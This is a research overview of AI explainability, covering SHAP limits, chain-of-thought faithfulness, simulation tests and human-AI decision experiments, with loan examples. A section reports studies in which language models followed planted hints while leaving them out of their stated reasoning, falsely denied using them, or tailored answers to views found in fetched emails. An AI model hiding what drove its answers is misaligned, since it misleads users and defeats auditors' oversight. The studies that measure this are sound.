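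The practical danger is greatest when people read a small Shapley value as proof that a feature does not matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical trial analysis that treated values near zero as showing that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival, a conclusion those values do not support.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a second impossibility result, which arises from correlated features and holds even for very simple functions. It avoids the problem by giving credit to groups of features. For the refused applicant, an explanation could give 15 points to high debt, 5 to the late payment and 15 to having both, without having to split the last 15 between them.

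Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered cases instead of inferring its behaviour from shares. Suppose a lender wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, their formula implies that five random trials would detect such an effect over 90% of the time for a single feature. For ten features that may act together, they estimate that about 20,000 trials are needed, which a computer can still run easily for most credit models.

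### Whether language models give their real reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the usual check on whether that reasoning is true to the model. A researcher adds a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

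Anthropic researchers applied this design in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from such research in which a model wrote that it saw no hint, even though it used one.

Newer measurements vary widely between models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) planted wrong hints in medical questions. Claude followed them 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, so a doctor reading their answers would rarely have known that a hint had influenced them.

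The answer a user sees can also omit information that appears in the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 452 cases in which a hint about the answer key influenced GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In 447 of them, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint, but its visible answer was only a letter. In a minority of cases, models instead gave invented technical reasons for the hinted answer. DeepSeek-R1 usually mentioned the hint in its visible answer too, though it still followed the hint in 328 of 498 cases of another type.

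Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer is not a reliable substitute for reading its reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning, which changed their answers, and then asked the models what had influenced them. Qwen3-235B disclosed the influence about 71% of the time when the inserted text gave a plausible reason, but only 18% of the time when the reason was blatantly inappropriate, which is the kind of influence an auditor is most interested in.

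Whether a model records an influence on its answer also depends on where the influence comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. Some of it was in the user's message and some in material that a software tool had fetched, such as emails. All 15 were less likely to record a decision to tailor their answer when the information came from a tool. They were also less likely to do so when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it.

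A lender's system that reads a loan officer's emails before rating applicants might adapt to the officer's views and leave no record of it. Instructing the models to name their sources did not reliably help, since it narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models but widened it for four.

Another test removes the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may have written its reasons after reaching the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions what this test measures, since a capable model may reach the right answer with or without written steps.

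Models can increasingly complete tasks without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) defined a task's length as the time a person would need for it, and measured the length at which models succeed half the time without any written reasoning. That length has doubled roughly every year for six years, reaching just over three minutes with GPT-5.5. When a model makes a short judgement about a loan, the steps it writes may therefore not be what produced the answer.

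OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose five measures that developers should publish, including faithfulness scores. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes all five, although each measure has been reported by at least one of them.

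### Whether an approximate explanation is good enough

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Any short explanation leaves things out, and a loan officer who mentions an applicant's debt but not her income has not misdescribed the decision. This argument is weaker when the explanation omits the factor that changed the answer, because the reader cannot find out what would change it back.

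Mayne and colleagues offer a more practical standard, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave a second language model one case and the first model's answer, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a similar case, both with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removes:

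(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 25%, because the error rate has fallen by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations were useful on average, though most of the errors remained.

The researchers also counted explanations that led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, which happened about 7% of the time for the strongest models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car carry on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Someone who read only the first answer would have believed that the model was following its stated principle, but one altered case showed that it wasn't.

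How much error is tolerable depends on what the explanations are for. A developer looking for faults reads many explanations, and a misleading one wastes some of their time. An applicant gets only one and cannot tell whether it is misleading. If 7% of a lender's explanations were misleading, 700 of every 10,000 refused applicants would get the wrong reasons.

Leonelli argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. That is true if nobody checks the explanation, but the explanation can suggest what to test. If the lender reruns the model without the late payment and the predicted risk falls from 45% to 25%, the applicant knows how the model itself responds to that change.

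### What to ask a supplier

A lender that buys a model with explanations can ask for evidence before it signs. These requests follow from the checks above:

| Request | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| The comparison group, the output being explained and the treatment of missing features | The supplier cannot state them, or they differ between applicants without a reason |
| Twenty explanations of the same applicant | The top reasons change from run to run |
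| Explanations from a model trained on shuffled repayment records | They look much like the real ones |
| Predictions with each named feature changed, separately and together | Changing the main reason barely moves the risk |
| For a language model, tests with planted hints, including hints in fetched documents | The hints change ratings and the stated reasons do not mention them |

The fourth request is the most useful for individual decisions, and the lender should be able to repeat it whenever an applicant complains. The contract therefore needs to give the lender the right to run altered cases through the model, including the exact version that made the disputed prediction.

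## Testing whether people understand the model and find its faults

If an explanation has helped a loan officer understand a model, the officer should be able to predict what the model will do with the next applicant. Researchers test this with forward simulation, in which a person sees a new case and predicts the model's output. Because the test is about the model's output and not whether the applicant will repay, an officer who expects an applicant to repay but thinks the model will refuse her because of her debt should answer "refuse".

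Mayne and colleagues gave language models a variant of the test called counterfactual simulation. A loan officer taking it would see the model's decision about one applicant and then predict its decision about the same applicant without, say, the late payment.

### Designing a fair test

A careless test can make a useless explanation look helpful. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, recommend four precautions:

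- Test people on different cases from the ones explained. A LIME explanation includes the predicted probability, so anyone looking at it can read off the answer.
- Measure how well people do after seeing the same example cases without explanations, because examples alone teach them something.
- Include as many wrong predictions as right ones. Otherwise an experienced loan officer could score well by judging who will repay, without knowing anything about the model.
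- Require an answer for every case, so that a method that explains only a few cases clearly gains no advantage.

Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) that people may improve on the second attempt through practice. They used separate groups instead, and gave one group heatmaps that contained no information about the model, in case seeing any heatmap made people look harder.

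Scoring people's predictions of a model's output as right or wrong works for accept-or-refuse decisions but not for models with many possible outputs. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people which of 36 squares a game-playing AI would choose next. A random guess is right less than 3% of the time, and right-or-wrong scoring gives a near miss the same score as a wild guess. The researchers therefore gave partial credit based on how highly the AI itself had rated the chosen square. When a model predicts a price or risk, researchers can measure how far the person's guess was from the model's output.

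### Why self-rated understanding is a poor substitute

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing them, but their answers are a poor measure of how well they can predict its behaviour. Hase and Bansal's participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the system's reasons, but the ratings did not predict who would then answer correctly.

An explanation can also raise confidence far more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw its answer to a similar question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation of that answer, their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

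Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it only partly overlapped the stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

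With a perfectly placed heatmap, people predicted 69% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 62.5% at an overlap of 85%, but the difference is too uncertain to interpret. Accuracy fell to 54% at an overlap of 70% and to 52.5% at 55%. In the 55% group, 37% of people still said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect heatmaps. Every group saw some kind of heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a misplaced one is worse than none.

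Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers, while many of the others scored close to chance. Forward simulation is an incomplete test of understanding. When asked what the AI was looking for, 9 of those 23 named the wrong pattern and 2 named none. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or been unable to put the rule into words.

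### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps the people who use it. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

The first experiment compared four versions of the model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers built the two-feature and eight-feature models to give the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from how they presented the model. A fifth group had no model.

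For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers measured three things.

**Simulation.** People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, while those shown the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those shown no formula.

**Following the model.** On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Following their model's predictions more closely would have helped, because these were more accurate on average than people's final estimates. Still, people with any version of the model did better than people without one.

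**Noticing large mistakes.** The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of size. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, so the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to the model's price. People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who used the model without seeing its formula. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula estimated its price less accurately than those who used the model without seeing it, and people without a model were the most accurate.

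The later experiments looked for the cause:

| Experiment | People | What was new | Did a visible formula make people correct the model's large mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

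The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction, using a quantity called the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,300,000 and settles on $1,100,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. People followed the predictions no more or less closely when the researchers attributed them to a human expert.

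Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a visible formula made people worse at correcting the mistake partly because their guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen. In the first two experiments, people could still see that guess when they gave their final estimate, so those who simulated the model well had an inflated number in front of them. This cannot be the whole reason, because the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the visible formula still did harm.

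They also suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, causing them to overlook the odd combination of rooms. The results fit this, but a formula with two features is not much to take in. People may instead have found the price more convincing because they could see how the model calculated it. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct, and the warning could have worked in either case.

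The researchers could see from the same formula that the model overpriced extra bathrooms, and they chose the unusual apartments to exploit this fault. They were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. This is a reason to expect readable models to help developers and auditors more than loan officers with a queue of applications. Still, the participants were members of the public using one simple model, and professionals might behave differently.

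### Explanations that help people predict the model

Post-hoc explanations have a mixed record. Hase and Bansal tested 32 students on two small neural networks, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's list of weighted features.
- Anchors, which are rules that keep the prediction the same as long as they hold.
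- The most similar typical case.
- A series of edits that ends by reversing the prediction.
- A combination of all four.

Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, from an average of about 71% without explanations. Similar cases raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. No method clearly helped with film reviews, and the combined explanation had no clear benefit even though students rated it among the best.

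These results are less firm than they look. The researchers made 20 such comparisons, and about one would pass the usual significance test by chance. The margins of error were around 9 points, so some of the other methods may have had smaller benefits that the experiment missed.

One of the film reviews shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. Students then had to predict the rating after an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict that the rating would become negative. Similarly, an applicant who knows that the lender's model refuses everyone with high debt and a late payment cannot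 infer what would happen without the late payment.

For images, whether heatmaps help depends on the task. Colin and colleagues had 1,150 people study examples of an image network's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predict its answers for new images without any heatmap. In the first task, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it classified leaves in a way that non-experts find hard to work out. The third used everyday photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. By the last of three sessions, people predicted this share of the answers correctly:

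| Training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Misclassified photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Uninformative heatmap | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| GradCAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Heatmaps helped most with the huskies and wolves, where it was nearly enough to know which part of the picture the network used. Once people saw that the heatmaps highlighted the snow and not the animal, they could apply the rule to any new picture. In the third task, none of the six heatmap methods helped reliably. Colin and colleagues found that methods tended to fail when people struggled to tell what in the highlighted area the network was responding to. Faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would help.

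Written explanations also seem to help most when they state a rule the reader can apply to the next case. In Hong and Roth's experiment, one of GPT-4's explanations mentioned programmes that give free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. This helped a participant predict its answer to a related question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. Another explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and so made the wrong prediction.

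Because human studies are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanations, for example by answering from what they already know. Hong and Roth also gave their test to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, although there were just two possible answers. People may therefore benefit less from self-explanations than Mayne and colleagues' scores suggest.

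### Finding faults in a model

People can predict a model's output without noticing that anything is wrong with the model. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Explanations helped participants recognise the problem. This fault is easy to find because snow is visible, has a name, and obviously should not determine whether an animal is a wolf.

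Less obvious faults are harder to find. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial images in which the researchers controlled which attributes biased the model, so they knew the right answer. People who saw counterfactual or concept-based explanations were no better at identifying those attributes than people who saw no explanations.

Technical training does not solve the problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted two popular tools too much and misused them. One tool was for additive models and the other was for SHAP. The additive models were readable, so the difficulty was not limited to post-hoc explanations such as SHAP.

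A person checking for unfair predictions has to find the reason for a prediction and recognise that it is unfair. Suppose a loan officer reads in an explanation that an applicant's postcode added 10 points to her predicted risk. Even if this is accurate, the officer cannot tell from it whether the postcode is standing in for ethnicity. To find that out, an auditor needs data on many applicants, such as whether people from different groups with the same predicted risk repay equally often. An officer who sees one explanation at a time cannot make this comparison.

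To test whether its reviewers would notice a fault, a lender can plant one. For instance, it could train a copy of its model on records altered so that every applicant from one branch appears to have defaulted. One group of reviewers would examine this copy with explanations and a second group without them. A third group should use explanations to examine an unaltered copy, because otherwise reviewers who report a fault in every model would look successful.

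### What people learn from explanations

A loan officer who reads hundreds of explanations may start to judge applicants by the reasons in them. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when explanations are wrong. They asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles with help from the language model GPT-4o. The AI's answers were always correct, but one group saw explanations that didn't match them, such as features of Art Deco for an Art Nouveau building. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words. Another language model graded the descriptions.

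| Help during the main task | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57% |
| AI answer only | 65% | 62% |
| AI answer and correct explanation | 73% | 60% |
| AI answer and wrong explanation | 63% | 55% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations damage people's later performance and reasoning. The evidence is modest, because each group had only 40 people. The difference in later accuracy between people given correct and wrong explanations was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.085). People given wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who saw only the AI's answers, but not significantly worse than people who had no AI. They classified more buildings correctly than the group without AI, probably because they learned from twelve correctly labelled photographs despite the wrong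 explanations.

A larger experiment found no lasting learning. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, had 1,200 people identify three easily confused species of wild bee. Participants labelled ten photographs alone, ten with help from the image classifier ResNet50, and ten more alone. Some saw only the classifier's prediction, with or without its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either named concepts marked as relevant or irrelevant, or similar photographs from the training data.

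People were more accurate while they had the network's help, but explanations helped no more than the prediction alone. Afterwards, all six groups were about as accurate as they had been at the start. Explanations also did not help people spot the network's mistakes. People who saw similar photographs agreed with 63% to 69% of its wrong predictions, compared with 47% for people who saw only the prediction.

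The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why only one found learning. The architecture AI was always right and described features in words, while the bee network made mistakes and its explanations were pictures. Participants in the architecture experiment also earned a bonus for each correct answer. The bee study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so tiredness by the last ten photographs could have hidden a small improvement.

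## Measuring whether explanations improve decisions

The third claim behind the explainability requirement is that people who understand a prediction make better decisions. This claim needs a separate test because, in the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its largest mistake.

### Three groups of decision-makers

Suppose a lender randomly divides its loan officers into three groups and gives them the same 100 past applications with known outcomes. One group works alone, another also sees the model's prediction, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. The results might look like this:

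| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 65 |
| Officers with the prediction | 74 |
| Officers with the prediction and an explanation | 75 |
| The model alone | 78 |

Of the ten extra correct decisions in the third row compared with the first, nine came from the prediction and one from the explanation. Comparing only those two rows would credit all ten to "explainable AI". Even with the explanation, the lender would have done better by following the model every time. An experiment needs a prediction-only group to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. It also needs a group working without AI to show synergy, which means that people and AI together do better than either does alone.

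Total scores also don't show how people reached them. If a model is right 80% of the time, an officer who follows it blindly is right 80% of the time. An officer who follows 90% of its correct predictions and corrects 40% of its wrong ones is also right 80% of the time, but only this second officer provides any oversight.

Researchers can see the difference by scoring the model's correct and wrong predictions separately. The agreement rate is the share of correct predictions that people follow. The recovery rate is the share of wrong predictions for which people nevertheless give the right answer. If p is the AI's accuracy, then

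accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery

The second officer's accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. By the same formula, a one-point rise in agreement raises accuracy p / (1 − p) times as much as a one-point rise in recovery. That ratio is 1.5 when the AI is right 60% of the time and 9 when it is right 90% of the time.

Recovery rates are hard to compare across tasks because they depend partly on the number of options. When the only options are to accept or refuse, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction automatically gives the right answer. With eight options, a person can correctly reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one.

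### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, scored decisions in this way in experiments on university students from scientific and technical subjects, who earned money for each correct answer. In one experiment, 80 students answered ten difficult questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from GPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that GPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. Each group had 20 people:

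| What people saw | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and GPT-5's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The formula gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5% with GPT-5's explanations, and 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 48.5% with its answers alone. The explanations raised both rates, so people followed GPT-5 more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

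The form of the explanations may have helped. The researchers asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer option, so a reader could compare its argument for a wrong answer with its explanation of the right one. Its probabilities were less useful because it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

People who saw the explanations did better than GPT-5's 60%. The experiment had no group working without AI, however, so it cannot confirm synergy.

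The results were different for visual puzzles, in which 100 students chose one of eight shapes to complete a pattern. The AI was again right on six out of ten. People working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and seeing the AI's answer raised this to 53.5%. Adding a heatmap brought accuracy to 55.0%, a written explanation to 57.0%, and the AI's probabilities to 60.5%. None of these additions improved accuracy significantly over the answer alone.

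Agreement was 84.2% with written explanations and 75.8% with probabilities. People who read explanations corrected 13 of the 80 wrong answers they saw, a recovery rate of 16.2%, while people who saw probabilities corrected 30 of 80, or 37.5%.

That gap is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. The first version of the paper described the differences in recovery as highly significant, but gave the same test result for recovery as for accuracy. The researchers issued a revision under a new title in August 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the revision reports no significant difference in recovery between the four groups with AI support (p = .055).

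The two groups also used different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, supplied the explained answers, and DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle, supplied the probabilities. The researchers chose ten puzzles separately for each group so that six predictions were correct and four were wrong. Some of the difference in recovery may therefore reflect how easy each system's mistakes were to spot.

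A smaller experiment avoided this problem by showing the same 27 people each piece of help in turn. They got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence did not rise when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit logic questions, which are already written in words, better than they suit patterns of shapes. The experiments cannot establish this because the model, the explanations and the quality of the probabilities also differed between the two tasks.

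### How the AI's accuracy changes the result

The AI in these experiments was right 60% of the time because the researchers selected the questions to make it so. An organisation with a more accurate AI can put its own value of p into the formula. If agreement and recovery stayed at the levels measured on the visual puzzles, the results would be:

| AI alone | People with explanations | People with probabilities |
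|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| 72% | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| 80% | 70.6% | 68.1% |
| 90% | 77.4% | 72.0% |

People shown explanations become more accurate than people shown probabilities once the AI is right more than about 72% of the time, because agreeing with the AI when it is right then matters more than recovering when it is wrong. By that point, however, both groups are less accurate than the AI alone, so simply following it would be more accurate. Someone who saw only the last two columns might miss this and conclude that explanations are the best choice for an accurate AI.

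People improve on the AI only if they correct more of its mistakes than they introduce by rejecting its correct predictions. That requires

(1 − p) × recovery > p × (1 − agreement)

At the rates measured on the puzzles, people given explanations would beat the AI only if its accuracy were below about 51%, and people given probabilities only if it were below about 61%. For the logic questions with GPT-5's explanations, the limit is about 81%. So even in the best case in these experiments, people would do worse than a sufficiently accurate AI unless they also became better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

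These figures are projections. People may follow an AI more readily if they rarely see it make a mistake, which would raise agreement and lower recovery. A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. A lender should therefore use the formula to decide what to test and then measure both rates with its own model.

### From feature lists to fluent prose

Earlier experiments found that giving people explanations helped little more than showing them the AI's prediction alone. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues had people classify beer and Amazon reviews and answer LSAT questions. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

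In another experiment from 2021, Alufaisan and colleagues asked people to predict whether offenders would commit another crime. Marusich and colleagues report that adding explanations to the AI predictions did not make people more accurate than the predictions alone did. Exceptions include a 2024 experiment at an art festival, in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

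Language models could have changed this by replacing lists of features with prose that anyone can read. Marusich and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2021 reoffending experiment, tested this on 320 people, who judged either students' course results or people's incomes. Participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, either alone or with its neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 76% of the cases the researchers tried.

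Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but people followed GPT-4o significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. People who saw only GPT-4o's prediction were better at telling its correct answers from its mistakes.

Relying more on an AI can have little effect on accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no task, and explanations make people five percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy then rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points. An experiment could easily miss a gain that small. People would also catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, even though they were slightly more accurate overall.

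More persuasive explanations did not help people outperform GPT-4o. About 30% of people did better than the model when they saw only its prediction, and about 31% did so with a neutral explanation. The shares were 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles, although the differences were not significant. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

The experiment had no group working without AI, and it used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer models. They did not expect these explanations to change the pattern, but they did not test them on people.

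Better understanding does not always change decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which language models turned SHAP results into short stories. The stories greatly improved people's scores on a test of how well they understood the model's reasoning, but did not affect whether their decisions matched the AI's.

### A field experiment on screening proposals

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers doing artificial tasks. One field experiment compared all three groups on real applications. MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose, had received 48 proposals for a health challenge in 2024. A group of 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions about which proposals should advance to the next round. One group worked alone, another saw pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, and the third saw recommendations with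 written reasons.

The researchers have changed their conclusions as they analysed the data further:

| Version | What it reported about explanations |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Evaluators followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, with no difference on objective ones |
| 2025 | Evaluators did better with either form of AI help than alone, but explanations brought no further improvement |
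| 2026 | Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with explanations did not |

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' first version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, mainly measured how often evaluators followed the AI. It warned that persuasive reasons could lead people to accept recommendations uncritically. But *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of that version, called the explained recommendations particularly effective because evaluators followed them more. That interpretation counts agreement as success even when the recommendation is wrong.

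In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) compared evaluators' decisions with in-depth expert evaluations. They reported that explanations increased compliance without improving quality, and might lead evaluators to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

The latest version is more critical of explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. The harm was concentrated in recommendations to reject, where evaluators who saw written reasons were more likely to turn down proposals that the expert panel would have advanced.

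Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators in this version agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time, with or without explanations. Those who worked alone, without seeing its recommendations, made the same choice as GPT-4 54% of the time. Researchers therefore also need a person-alone group to interpret agreement, because more than half of the decisions would have matched the AI's anyway.

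Explanations led evaluators to advance fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but also to reject more that the experts would have advanced. A lender that saw a similar pattern would make fewer bad loans but turn away more people who would have repaid. It might welcome that change if it minds a default more than the loss of a good borrower, though the rejected borrowers would not. An overall accuracy figure counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a trial should report the two separately.

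This experiment treated the judgements of four experts as the correct answers. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, and experts can undervalue unusual ideas. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the experiment is better evidence of how evaluators respond to written reasons than of the quality of advice from current models.

### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of the experiments reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

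The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If individual scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

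The average hides a large difference between tasks. Where people were better than the AI, combining them produced synergy (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the same design gave opposite results on two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

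Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for judging when the AI was wrong.

Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to synergy or to how much people improved with AI. The researchers concluded that the field should pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide the work. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the analysis compared different experiments with one another, and an average near zero could combine explanations that help with explanations that harm, as in Cohen and colleagues' two tasks.

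A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI, including language models. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by late October they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same as before. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

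This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). The result is encouraging, but it does not show that explanations caused the larger improvements, because those experiments may also have used stronger models or easier tasks. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. They also measured improvement against people without AI, whereas testing the third claim requires a comparison with people who see only the AI's prediction.

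### Feedback on outcomes

In most of these experiments, participants never learned whether their answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this makes people look worse at using AI than they are. Someone who sees the correct answer after each case can learn which kinds of prediction to trust and which reasons tend to accompany mistakes.

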